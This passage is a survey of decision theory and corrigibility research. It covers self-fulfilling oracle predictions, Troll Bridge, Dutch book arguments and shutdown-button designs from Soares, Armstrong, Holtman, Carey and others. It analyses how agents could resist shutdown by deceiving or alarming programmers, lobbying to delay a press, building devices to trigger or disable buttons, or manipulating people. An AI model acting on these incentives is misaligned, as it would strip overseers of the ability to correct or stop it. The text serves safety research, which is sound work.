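Training never rewards the predictor for anything that happens because people read its answers. A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, selects what to release. If several answers are consistent, it selects one by explicit criteria that people can audit, and these may favor a safer answer. If none is consistent, it can release the one that comes closest. It can also withhold an answer when the predicted risk of harm is too high.

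Under this arrangement, code that people can inspect chooses among self-fulfilling answers, instead of a trained network. The arrangement still depends on good estimates for answers the system never gives, and Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating these counterfactuals accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Their safety argument covers a single predictor, not several that interact, as the two backup oracles did.

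Heitzig worries about how an oracle chooses among self-fulfilling predictions. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Whether the oracle announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the announcement makes that probability correct. An oracle that picks one of these values therefore determines the startup's chance of success, and a capable system might learn to manipulate any rule for picking to get outcomes it favours. He proposes that the oracle instead report a set of values, determined by a rule fixed in advance.

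Let f(C) be the outcome to expect if the oracle reports the set C. A reader may narrow C down to any smaller set C′ and act on that. Heitzig's oracle reports the smallest set C for which

{ f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C } = C

The set contains exactly the outcomes that can result when a reader narrows the answer down. Narrowing it to the empty set counts as giving no answer, so the set always contains the outcome to expect when no answer is given.

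For the company, that outcome is 6. Announcing 6 leads to 7.8, announcing 7.8 leads to 8.88, and the values keep rising towards 10.5. If the oracle must report an interval, and investors react to an interval as they would to some value inside it, the report is "6 to 10.5", which runs from the counterfactual oracle's answer to the self-fulfilling one.

The founder's case is less satisfying. Heitzig gives her a 0.4 chance of success without an answer. Announcing 0.4 would lower it to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it further, and so on towards 0.1. Under the same conditions as before, the oracle reports "0.1 to 0.4". Heitzig defends leaving out 0.9, which is also self-fulfilling, on the grounds that someone who starts from 0.4 and keeps asking will never get there, but the founder might want to know that a confident forecast would come true. Under a variant of the rule that includes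 every self-fulfilling value, the oracle reports "0.1 to 0.9", which is too wide to be of much use to her. In Heitzig's version of the story, where a wide range unsettles her, hearing this would leave her chance at about 0.41.

Like the counterfactual oracle, Heitzig's method uses a prediction of what would happen without an answer, and it builds the set up from there. It also needs an estimate of how people would react to every other report the oracle might make. Only the report the oracle actually makes is tested against an outcome, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the reactions to the rest.

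## Which counterfactuals about one's own action are right

An agent can't directly test, from experience, its estimate of what would follow from an action it doesn't take, so judging one such estimate better than another requires some other standard. Researchers have mostly used four: agreement with observed frequencies, agreement with causal mechanisms, good results for the agent, and resistance to bets that are sure to lose money. All four support taking the $10 bill over the $5 bill, but they give different results when something other than the agent's action depends on how the agent chooses.

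### Four standards

The counterfactual "if I crossed, the bridge would probably fail" is right by the standard of frequencies if the bridge usually fails when the agent crosses. The test environment discussed earlier, from *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, uses both this standard and that of good results, since it scores accuracy and utility. The faulty bridge shows the weakness of using frequencies alone, since the agent's 90% estimate was accurate but a bad reason to stay put.

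Accurate frequencies can also lead an agent to worse results. In a case from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10, and receives a large reward, say $100, whenever a predictor expects it to take the $5. An agent that nearly always takes the $5 gets $105 a round, but it gets $110 when it occasionally takes the $10, so it learns to take the $10. Once it nearly always takes the $10, the predictor expects this and the reward stops. The agent now gets $10 a round, and only $5 when it occasionally takes the $5. Its estimates were accurate at both stages, but it ends up with $95 less a round than when it nearly always took the $5.

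Causal theorists hold fixed whatever the action can't affect. Their simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem rests on a principle that *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* calls "Could-Have-Done-Better", which says not to choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. One-boxing violates this principle because taking both boxes would leave you exactly $1,000 better off. The philosopher Arif Ahmed replies that whatever supports the principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, and causal decision theory appears to violate the principle for sequences.

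It is also unclear whether an agent should evaluate an action by what it causes. Suppose two people push a car that either could have moved alone. Each push helps cause the car to move, but the car would have moved without it. Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) uses cases like this, among others, to argue that an agent should ask which outcomes would be likely if it acted, and that this theory is different from, and better than, one based on what the action causes. Gallow disagrees in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, pointing out that the earliest versions of causal decision theory used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation.

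Judging counterfactuals by the results agents get from using them favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. But the claim that an agent would have got more if it had reasoned differently is itself a counterfactual, and a causal decision theorist will evaluate it holding the box's contents fixed.

It seems easier to agree that a decision theory is flawed if following it leads to a sure loss. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which causal decision theory recommends an action that loses money on average, and extends it to a sequence in which the loss is certain. Abram Demski has a more general sure-loss argument, which applies to any way of evaluating counterfactuals. He also uses the Troll Bridge problem to argue that conditioning isn't the right way to evaluate them.

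### Troll Bridge

An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, and going through the stream instead is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic, the troll destroys the bridge, which is worth −10. The results about this problem are due to Sam Eisenstat.

In the purely logical version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, and the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent searches for proofs, follows the chicken rule, and stays off the bridge if its options tie. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

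1. Suppose that arithmetic proves P, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent's code allows two reasons for crossing. Either it proved that it wouldn't cross, or it proved that crossing gets 10.
3. If it proved that crossing gets 10, this contradicts P unless it doesn't cross. The two proofs together therefore amount to a proof that it doesn't cross.
4. In both cases, then, arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross. Arithmetic can also verify that an agent with such a proof crosses, because the chicken rule makes it do so.
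5. Arithmetic has now proved a contradiction, so it is inconsistent. The troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if arithmetic proves P, P is true. All of this reasoning can be carried out in arithmetic, and by Löb's theorem arithmetic therefore proves P.

The agent finds the proof of P, sees that staying off the bridge gets 0, and takes the stream.

Armstrong objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does when it finds no useful proof. Demski answered that one can change the troll to match the agent, as long as the troll still punishes the agent when it crosses for a bad reason. He also thought it would be worrying in itself if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail.

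An agent that acts only on proofs has a decent excuse for staying off the bridge. It can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. An agent with probabilities should be able to take a small risk. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that its logic is unsound. If crossing has no bearing on that chance, crossing is worth

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8

and the agent should cross. Demski's probabilistic version shows that an agent that conditions on its own action won't.

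This agent assigns probability one to anything its logic proves. It crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and stays if it assigns probability zero to staying. Otherwise it compares the conditional expected utilities of crossing and staying, and crosses only if crossing has the higher one. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because it assigned probability zero to crossing.

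Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing gets −10. The agent is then sure of getting −10 conditional on crossing, so staying looks better. It would cross only if it gave crossing probability zero, in which case the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10. So if the logic proves that crossing gets −10, crossing does get −10, and by Löb's theorem the logic proves it. The agent becomes certain that crossing gets −10, whatever chance it originally gave to its logic being unsound.

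The size of the possible loss doesn't matter either. If losing the bridge lowered the agent's utility by only 0.000001, the agent would still give up a likely gain of 10 to avoid it.

Exploration doesn't solve the agent's problem, because a random crossing is also a crossing for a bad reason. If the troll punishes random crossings too, much the same proof works. Demski claims that an agent using logical induction could cross safely for a long time, getting 10 in every ordinary round, and then find the proof and stop. He omits the derivation, so the case for logical inductors is weaker than the other two. One reader suggested checking what happens when a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth wants to cross. Another questioned whether Löb's theorem applies to an agent that can find only finitely many proofs. Demski's answer to this worry is that the agent only has to respect the proofs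 it finds, and eventually find this one.

An agent that learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning can get past the troll if it initially expects crossing to go well. It therefore crosses, and each success confirms the expectation.

### Whether the agent is making a mistake

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. That would mean proving its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so the bridge would blow up and the agent should not cross. On this reading, the agent has correctly learned that it crosses only when its logic is inconsistent.

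Demski answered with an example from chess. Suppose a player could force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the sequence, so she rejects the move. Her reasoning is circular if she considers the move bad only because someone who made it would go on to play badly.

The commenter pointed out that a player whose skill varies from day to day might sensibly treat an odd move as evidence about how well she is playing today. Demski agreed, and conceded that the proof-based agent might be reasoning in the same legitimate way, since it has a prior reason never to cross. He did not concede this for the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk and had no reason to think crossing foolish apart from the circular argument.

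Another commenter distinguished an observer's question from the agent's. Someone who sees an agent of this design step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. The agent, however, needs to know what its crossing would cause, and crossing can't make arithmetic inconsistent. This seems the better reading of the probabilistic version. As at the faulty bridge, the agent mistakenly treats its own action as a symptom, here of unsound logic rather than an internal fault. In Troll Bridge, though, the correlation doesn't have to exist beforehand, because the agent's willingness to act on it creates it.

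### A bet against the agent's own counterfactuals

If conditioning fails at Troll Bridge, an agent might use other counterfactuals. Demski's Dutch book argument limits how far these can differ from the agent's conditional expectations. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

Newcomb's problem provides the numbers. Suppose an agent hasn't finished deliberating, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will take only the opaque box. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the chance that the box is full is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.98%. An agent that intervenes on its action therefore values one-boxing at $19,800, although its expected winnings conditional on one-boxing are $990,000. A bookmaker who knows only these figures can exploit the gap:

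1. Before the agent decides, the bookmaker offers it a contract for $2,000. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays its winnings from the box minus $19,800, and the agent owes the difference if this is negative. If the agent takes both boxes, the contract is void.
2. Conditional on one-boxing, the contract is worth $990,000 − $19,800 = $970,200 on average. There is a 1% chance of one-boxing, so the contract is worth $9,702 in advance, and the agent buys it.
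3. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $1,000. If the agent considers taking one box, it now uses its causal estimate of $19,800, which makes the contract worth nothing. If it considers taking both boxes, the contract is void. Selling looks better either way.
4. The agent has paid $2,000 and got $1,000 back, so it has lost $1,000 whatever it chose and whatever was in the box.

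For an action a and utility U, the contract's value in advance is

P(a) × |E(U | do(a)) − E(U | a)|

Here E(U | do(a)) is the agent's counterfactual expectation, of whatever kind, and E(U | a) is its conditional expectation. If a has positive probability and the two differ, the bookmaker can find a price at which the agent will buy.

The argument assumes that the agent uses conditional probabilities when it bets in advance and counterfactual ones when it acts. It also assumes that neither buying the contract nor adding the option to sell changes how likely the agent is to take each action. Dutch book arguments usually assume that bets don't change anything else, but this is a stronger assumption when the bet is about the agent's own choice. One critic of an earlier version showed that a bet large enough to tempt the agent onto a different path also changes what taking that path indicates.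 Demski responds by keeping the bets small. In the newer version, the contract is also worth nothing to the agent at the moment of choice, so it gives the agent no reason to choose differently.

### The causal theorist's replies

The agent observes nothing between the two offers. A causal theorist might still say that it is right to change its mind, because it knows more about what it is doing by the time it sells. But even if considering an action counted as learning something, the agent would sell no matter which action it considered, and an agent that can foresee this should never have bought the contract.

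The theorist does better to deny that the agent is uncertain about its choice. An agent that knows its own values and beliefs can often work out that it will take both boxes. One-boxing then has probability zero, so the contract is worthless in advance and the bookmaker can't sell it. The chance that the box is full is 1%, so two-boxing is worth $11,000 under both conditioning and intervention. The two methods disagree only about one-boxing, and the argument doesn't apply to an action the agent is certain not to take. Demski accepts this limit but replies that real agents are rarely so sure of their choices, and that a theory of rational choice should give good advice even to agents that don't always follow it.

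The limit also takes effect gradually as the action becomes less likely. If the chance of one-boxing falls from 1% to one in a million, the contract's value falls from $9,702 to about 98 cents. An agent with limited time to think can't avoid every small loss, so it may reasonably tolerate a large disagreement about an action it almost certainly won't take. For actions of probability zero, Demski gets only a weaker result, which needs another rule to supply the missing conditional expectation. The bookmaker can pay the agent to accept a contract that the agent thinks will never apply. When the agent then considers the action, it would rather take the action and pay to cancel the contract than take the action and keep the contract. But it does neither, so it loses nothing.

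Alex Mennen, a commenter, objected that the agent's loss is not certain if it one-boxes only when random exploration overrides its choice. The agent sells the contract as part of its preferred plan of taking both boxes, so when exploration makes it take one box, it may still hold the contract and collect. Demski replied that causal decision theory would still recommend the losing trade, even if the exploring agent didn't always carry it out.

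For a similar reason, the argument does not require the agent at the faulty bridge to accept the 90% failure rate. Suppose the agent has insurance that pays 100 if it crosses and the bridge fails. It decides to stay put, but the fault still makes it cross one time in a thousand, so the insurance is worth 0.001 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.09. If the agent equates deciding to stay with staying, it will value the insurance at zero and sell it too cheaply. If it instead treats the fault as part of its surroundings, it will keep the insurance and can still expect the bridge to fail only 1.1% of the time when it *decides* to cross. This fix doesn't work in Newcomb's problem if the agent is uncertain about its decision itself.

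### Keeping the two estimates separate

Demski suggests that an agent's counterfactual expectations should match its conditional ones without being calculated from them. He doesn't conclude that agents should choose by conditioning, because Troll Bridge counts against that.

Suppose an agent's counterfactual and conditional estimates for crossing the troll's bridge are both 10. If it found a proof that crossing gets −10, its conditional estimate would fall to −10, but its counterfactual estimate could stay at 10. It would still cross because it considered crossing a good idea, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. Since a proof that crossing gets −10 would no longer lead to that outcome, the argument can't use Löb's theorem. With no such proof to find, both estimates can stay at 10, and the bookmaker has no difference between them to exploit.

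A troll could instead punish any agent whose two estimates would differ in this way. But that troll would punish every agent that doesn't choose by conditioning, and agents that do choose by conditioning never cross. No agent could cross safely, so refusing to cross would not be a mistake.

This example assumes the right estimates and doesn't explain how an agent would arrive at them. Demski compares the task to early probability theory, which progressed by finding rules for keeping beliefs coherent, without first settling which beliefs are correct. A minimal rule for counterfactuals is that if "B would follow from A" and A happens, then B happens. An agent can test such a claim by doing A. The rule is weak enough to permit two-boxing, so Demski wants stronger ones that would make the two kinds of estimate converge as the agent learns. He conjectures that a patient agent's estimates would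 converge on their own in an environment without irreversible traps, because a large difference between its estimates for an action is a good reason to try that action. An agent that fears a trap may never try the action, so its estimates could differ forever. Demski hasn't yet constructed a theory with these properties.

### Starting from rational preference

The philosopher Andrew Bacon argues that counterfactuals are fixed by their role in rational preference. This reverses the usual order, in which a theorist first decides what would happen under each action and then which action to prefer. Fernandes similarly argues in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* that justifying a method of evaluating counterfactuals requires showing what role they play and that the method suits it, not just that they matter to decisions.

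This kind of standard can rule out some candidates. It would be irrational to prefer the $5 because of the spurious counterfactual about the $10 bill, even though that counterfactual is true in the ordinary logical sense of "if". So that sense of "if" can't be the one that guides rational preference. The faulty bridge counts against conditioning in the same way, if one agrees that the agent should cross.

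The standard is much less help with Newcomb's problem. One-boxers think it rational to prefer the single box, so they conclude that taking it would bring a million dollars. Two-boxers think it rational to prefer both boxes, so they conclude that taking one would bring $1,000 less than taking both. Each side derives its counterfactuals from a preference that the other rejects. Choosing the simplest account that fits the cases everyone agrees on doesn't settle the matter, because intervention and functional decision theory both recommend taking the $10 and crossing the faulty bridge. We can use the standard to rank these two accounts only if we already have a view about Newcomb's problem, on which they disagree.

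The table compares the positions on all four problems. It leaves out the proposal to change an agent's values, because that proposal doesn't alter how the agent evaluates its actions. The entries for the agent that chooses without counterfactuals refer to Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's design, which tests promises of high reward.

| Position | Five-and-ten | Faulty bridge | Newcomb's problem | Troll Bridge |
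|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | $10, if both actions have positive probability | Stays | One box | Stays |
| Intervention on the action | $10 | Crosses | Both boxes | Crosses, if its logic is probably sound |
| Proof search with the chicken rule | $10 | No verdict, because the outcome depends on chance | One box, if the predictor is perfect | Stays |
| Functional decision theory | $10 | Crosses | One box | Depends on whether its graph links its output to the soundness of its logic |
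| No counterfactuals | $10 | Crosses, if tests without the fault go well | One box, if the predictor foresees its tests | Crosses, unless the troll punishes tests |

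## Whether acting on a false supposition makes an agent exploitable or unsafe

Demski's bookmaker profits from an agent with inconsistent estimates. Designers who steer an agent with a false supposition deliberately create a similar vulnerability, because the steering works by making the agent act on the wrong odds. The best-studied case is an agent that acts as if nobody will press its shutdown button.

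### A button between two actions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They study the simplest kind of correction, switching the agent off, in a three-step model. The agent takes a first action, observes whether the programmers press a shutdown button, and then takes a second action, which may be to shut down.

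The programmers have two utility functions. U_N is their first attempt to describe what they want from the agent, and it may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. U_S rewards shutting down. They need to combine these into a single function U that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
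4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only insofar as they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious method is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and to give the agent a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. In an invented example, the agent's normal plan is worth 100 if nobody presses, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by deceiving the programmers or raise it to 90% by alarming them. Either kind of interference reduces its utility by 2.

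| | c = 50 | c = 98 | c = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | 75 | 99 | 125 |
| Deceive the programmers | 93.2 | 98 | 103.2 |
| Alarm the programmers | 54.8 | 98 | 144.8 |

The agent leaves the programmers alone only if the reward c is between 95.5 and 100.5. It tries to prevent the button press if c is lower and to cause it if c is higher. If c is too high and the agent can't reach the button, it may do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

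The safe range also narrows as the agent loses less by interfering. If it lost 0.01 instead of 2, the range would be only 0.025 wide. The range shifts with the agent's prospects too, so if those doubled after the programmers had set c, the old reward would be far too low.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same pattern in a multi-step simulation. His agent runs a car factory, where a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. After six steps, people press a button that makes each further petrol car worth −2. The agent can give up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or later press, and it lobbies for a later one. The lobbying stops if an electric car is worth exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one.

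### Why the agent plans as if nobody will press

Since no fixed reward is safe, Soares and colleagues let the reward depend on the agent's first action a. They adapt Armstrong's utility indifference and define

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

with the correction

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Once the agent has seen a press, it can no longer change f(a), so it chooses its second action to maximize U_S and shuts down. This meets the first requirement.

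When it chooses its first action, it has to consider both cases. If somebody presses, its expected utility is

E[U_S | press, a] + E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a] = E[U_N | no press, a]

If nobody presses, its expected utility is E[U_N | no press, a] by definition. The two cases have the same value, so for any probability p of a press,

E[U | a] = p × E[U_N | no press, a] + (1 − p) × E[U_N | no press, a] = E[U_N | no press, a]

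The probability p no longer appears in the calculation, and the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it conditioned on nobody pressing the button. In the example above, it values leaving the programmers alone at 100 and both kinds of interference at 98, so it won't give up any utility just to make a press more or less likely.

The formula works only if a button press and no button press both have positive probability. Holtman's simulated agent can predict the press with certainty, and the expected value of U_N given no press is then 0/0. When he told the simulator to treat this undefined value as zero, the agent went back to lobbying.

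### A lottery ticket and a device

The derivation shows that the agent won't give up utility to change p, but the agent may still interfere with the button, because it can change what an unpressed button indicates. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss is worth 5, but the agent can first build a small arm that presses the button on tails. Then, if the button has not been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10.

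Benja Fallenstein, a co-author, illustrated the objection with a lottery. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and has a one in ten million chance of winning 1,000,000, and the agent's normal plan is worth 100. The agent considers buying a ticket and building a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins.

| | Value to an ordinary U_N-maximiser | Value to the indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 100 | 100 |
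| Ticket, no device | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Ticket and device | about 0.1 | 1,000,099 |

The ordinary agent's figure for the device assumes that a shutdown is worth nothing under U_N. Given that the button is not pressed, the ticket has won, so the indifferent agent buys the ticket and builds the device. The agent then almost certainly loses and shuts itself down. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls such a device an "infinite improbability drive", because the agent behaves as if committing to press the button after bad luck could prevent the bad luck.

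The same reasoning can make the agent dangerous to people. An agent without access to its own shutdown button might commit to doing something destructive after any disappointment, so that the programmers would press the button. If people tended to shut it down after events that U_N counts as very good news, it would have a reason to change those people.

Holding the probability of a press constant in the agent's calculations doesn't help. One attempted repair of Armstrong's method always weights the case without a press at 75% and the case with a press at 25%. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent arranges to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then always misses in the case without a press, which still has a weight of 75%. The agent acts as if it had cut the risk to 25%, though the real risk is still 99%.

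As in the faulty bridge case, a correlation misleads the agent, but here the agent creates the correlation for its own benefit. Soares and colleagues note the resemblance to evidential decision theory and suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this part of the problem.

### Armstrong's reply and the ruinous bet

Armstrong replied that his original proposal conditions on a chance event that the agent can't influence, not on the button press. Suppose the signal from the button travels along a wire that fails one time in a trillion. The agent switches to U_S only if somebody presses the button and the signal gets through. The correction then compensates the agent with the utility it would have expected if somebody had pressed the button and the signal had failed.

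This agent assigns accurate odds to the button being pressed, but plans as if the signal would fail after any press. If its ticket loses and the device presses the button, the agent plans as if it will carry on without the money it spent on the ticket. The ticket and device together are therefore worth 99 + 0.1 = 99.1, the same as the ticket alone, and the agent buys neither.

Fallenstein accepted that this seems to block the lottery device as long as the wire's failures are independent of everything the agent does. She had no proof that every such device would fail. If the agent could tamper with the wire, it could press the button and arrange for the signal to get through unless its ticket won, and the device would work again.

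She replied that the agent would still make terrible bets. Suppose it has $1,000 and offers a businessperson a deal. The agent will make sure that somebody presses its button. If the signal gets through, the businessperson gets the $1,000. If the signal fails, the agent gets $10,000. The businessperson expects to gain almost exactly $1,000. The agent plans as if the signal will fail, so it values the deal at $10,000. It presses its own button, loses its money and shuts down. The bet therefore gives it a reason to violate the third requirement, which is the kind of reason the correction was supposed to remove.

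A better correction formula can't remove these bets while keeping the behaviour Armstrong wants. By Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 13, such an agent behaves exactly like one that considers the event impossible, so it will stake everything against the event. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that Armstrong's version avoids some of the problems with theirs, but say that it leads the agent to take bad gambles. It is still disputed whether designers can keep such bets away from the agent.

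Whether an agent that acts on a false supposition can be exploited depends on what the agent does. An oracle that answers one question and owns nothing has nothing to bet. An agent that runs a business can't avoid decisions that amount to bets, such as how much to invest in equipment it can use only if nobody stops it. Designers could forbid explicit bets on the signal, but they would have trouble listing every contract, purchase and loan whose value depends on it.

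### No reason to keep the button working

Requirement four fails even if nobody offers the agent a bet. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. A version that stops the machines when somebody presses the button takes slightly longer to write and lowers U_N by 0.01. With the other version, the machines keep running after somebody presses it, which lowers U_S by 1,000,000.

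The agent chooses the version that can't stop. If somebody presses the button, U_S falls by 1,000,000, but the correction subtracts the expected value of U_S, so the correction rises by the same amount and cancels the loss, leaving only the 0.01 gain under U_N. Soares and colleagues prove this for any gain under U_N, however small, and any loss under U_S, however large.

They trace the failure to a conflict between requirements four and five. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser before the button is pressed can't devote any resources to what happens afterward. Telling the agent to preserve the button above all else would be no better, because it might use its resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. The programmers also have to define shutting down, which is hard if the agent is halfway through constructing a building and stopping the machines at once could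 injure someone.

The agent might not keep its own shutdown button either. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) models a system that has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of the cases with an error, the system does something that harms the human by 50. This lowers the human's average result by 2.5, and the human can never gain more than 2, so the system does more harm than good. A shutdown button that always works raises the average to 0.9.

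Carey then lets the system avoid the situation in which its shutdown button works. If it shuts down in that situation, it receives the same reward it would have received by continuing. If avoiding the button reduces its reward by a trivial amount, it keeps the button and the human still gets 0.9. If avoiding the button increases its reward by a trivial amount, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it avoids the button and the human's average is negative again. If the system is exactly indifferent, its choice is undefined. It could let the human break ties, but a system that is always indifferent about shutting down would then have to defer to the human whenever shutdown was possible, and would lose the autonomy its designers wanted.

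### Intervening on the press

Jessica Taylor's causal indifference applies Pearl's method to the button. As Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formalise it, the agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

This solves both of the problems above. When the agent supposes that nobody presses the button, it cuts the link between the lottery ticket and the button, so the ticket still almost certainly loses and the device is useless. On the building site, software that can't stop the machines gains 0.01 in the first term and loses 1,000,000 in the second, so the agent writes the version that can stop them. Carey and Everitt show that causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exists, whereas ordinary indifference requires that the agent will still be able to obey no matter what it does first.

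Causal indifference doesn't protect people from manipulation that is rewarded for reasons other than its effect on their requests. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a human wants the system to shut down half of the time, and would normally ask it to. The system gets slightly more reward if it manipulates the human, who then sometimes fails to ask. Neither kind of indifferent agent gains anything from changing the request, but both manipulate the human for the extra reward. Both obey every request they receive, yet the human's average utility is −1/4.

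The agent also still accepts losing bets, though of a different kind, because the formula gives the two cases equal weight however unlikely a press is. Suppose the true chance of a press is 1%, both utility functions value money, and somebody offers the agent a bet that wins $3 if there is a press and loses $2 if there isn't. The agent values the bet at 3 − 2 = 1 and accepts, but its true expected result is 0.01 × 3 − 0.99 × 2 = −$1.95. Other weights would only change which bets the agent accepts by mistake, unless they happened to match the true probabilities. Even then, the agent would have to ignore its own influence on those probabilities.

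### Learners that overlook interruptions

Some learning algorithms ignore interruptions without any correction. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied whether agents that learn from rewards would learn to avoid being interrupted if people sometimes forced them to do nothing for a few steps.

Suppose a robot can work in a room, where its best action earns 10, or in a corridor, where it earns 7. In the room, people interrupt it half the time, and it then earns nothing.

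A Q-learning agent estimates the value of each action in each situation, and values a situation by the best action available there. It may learn that doing nothing in the room gives no reward, but it still values the room at 10 and keeps going there. An agent using a related algorithm called Sarsa learns from the actions it actually takes. It values the room at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and moves to the corridor, so it has learned to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa after each interruption as if it had taken its best action. They also show that a version of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, can be interrupted safely, and that interruptions needn't stop these agents from learning to behave optimally in the long run.

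The Q-learner acts on the false supposition that it will always be able to take its best action. This makes it easy to interrupt, but it earns 5 on average in the room when it could have earned 7 in the corridor. The result also covers only agents that don't reason about themselves or change their own code. A more capable agent that understood what the button does could work out, before ever being interrupted, that an interruption would reduce its reward.

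### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman designed a correction for agents that do understand the button. In his model, the world contains the agent's reward function, which the agent or something else could alter. He argues that Soares and colleagues reached their pessimistic result about preserving the button partly because they placed the utility function outside the world, where nothing could damage it and the agent had no reason to protect it.

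When somebody presses the button in state x, Holtman's agent receives

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

V_N(x) is what the agent would earn from state x onwards if it kept its normal goal, and V_S(x) is what it will earn with its new goal. From the press onwards, the agent therefore expects a total of V_S(x) + (V_N(x) − V_S(x)) = V_N(x). The calculation starts from the state in which the press happened, so it doesn't condition on a press that didn't happen, and 0/0 never arises.

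In the car factory, an agent without the correction lobbies to delay the press, and with enough influence it postpones the press beyond the end of the 25-step simulation. With the correction, the agent makes petrol cars for six steps, then accepts the press and switches to electric cars, at every level of influence that Holtman shows.

Holtman's correction also stops the agent from benefiting when an arm presses the button. In his test, the agent can take a gamble that doubles its production for one step if it wins. If it loses, production stops for that step and an arm presses the button. With Soares and colleagues' correction, the agent gambles even when its chance of winning is 30%. With Holtman's, it refuses at 40%, is indifferent at 50% and accepts at 60%. Holtman's agent judges the gamble by its true odds, but it ignores the arm's effect on the button, so it can still violate the third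 requirement.

To meet requirement four, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever V_S falls below a set threshold. Without the penalty, the agent is indifferent to whether a second assembly line can stop making petrol cars. The penalty leads it to build a line that can stop, and to give up one car to protect its ability to make electric ones.

Holtman concludes that the agent meets all five requirements and a sixth, that it maintain the equipment it will need after a press. The support for this is uneven. He proves that the agent behaves as required before and after the press if it can preserve its reward function and if neither rewards nor anything else in the world depends on which function it holds. Requirements two and three also depend on engineers designing the button so that tampering with it takes a lot of resources. If pressing or disabling it raised production by even 1%, the agent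 would do so. For some kinds of sub-agent, he relies on the expectation that a capable agent will prefer to keep control of what it builds.

Holtman found one loophole because he couldn't complete the proof without the third assumption. If a machine could detect which reward function an agent holds, the agent might build one that would sabotage electric car production only if the agent held the new goal alone. The real agent holds the combined function, so the sabotage would never happen. But it would still lower V_S(x), which the correction subtracts, and so raise the agent's reward. He closes this loophole with a revised correction that doesn't need the second and third assumptions.

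The layer leaves the agent exploitable. Holtman's agent will stop production to improve its petrol assembly line just before the button press, even though it can predict that it will never use the improvement. A buyer could also exploit it by offering one extra petrol car now in return for half of its electric cars after the switch. The contract lowers V_S(x), but that term cancels out of the agent's total, so the agent accepts as long as V_S(x) stays above the threshold. The penalty limits how much the agent can give away, but it doesn't stop the agent from accepting bad trades.

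### Preferences only between lives of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed in 2025 that designers train agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent prefers making five paperclips to making four if both lives end in shutdown at step 3, but it has no preference between any life that ends at step 3 and any that ends at step 10.

Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two options will choose whichever one comes with an extra dollar, which is why a trivial gain was enough to make Carey's system avoid its button. If Thornley's agent lacks a preference between a short life and a long one, adding a paperclip to the long life doesn't create a preference.

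Thornley's agent also differs from one that believes it won't be shut down. An agent with that belief plans only for a long life, so it will spend its first three steps on a factory that starts producing at step 4, however likely a shutdown at step 3 is. Thornley's agent also cares how many paperclips it makes if its life is short.

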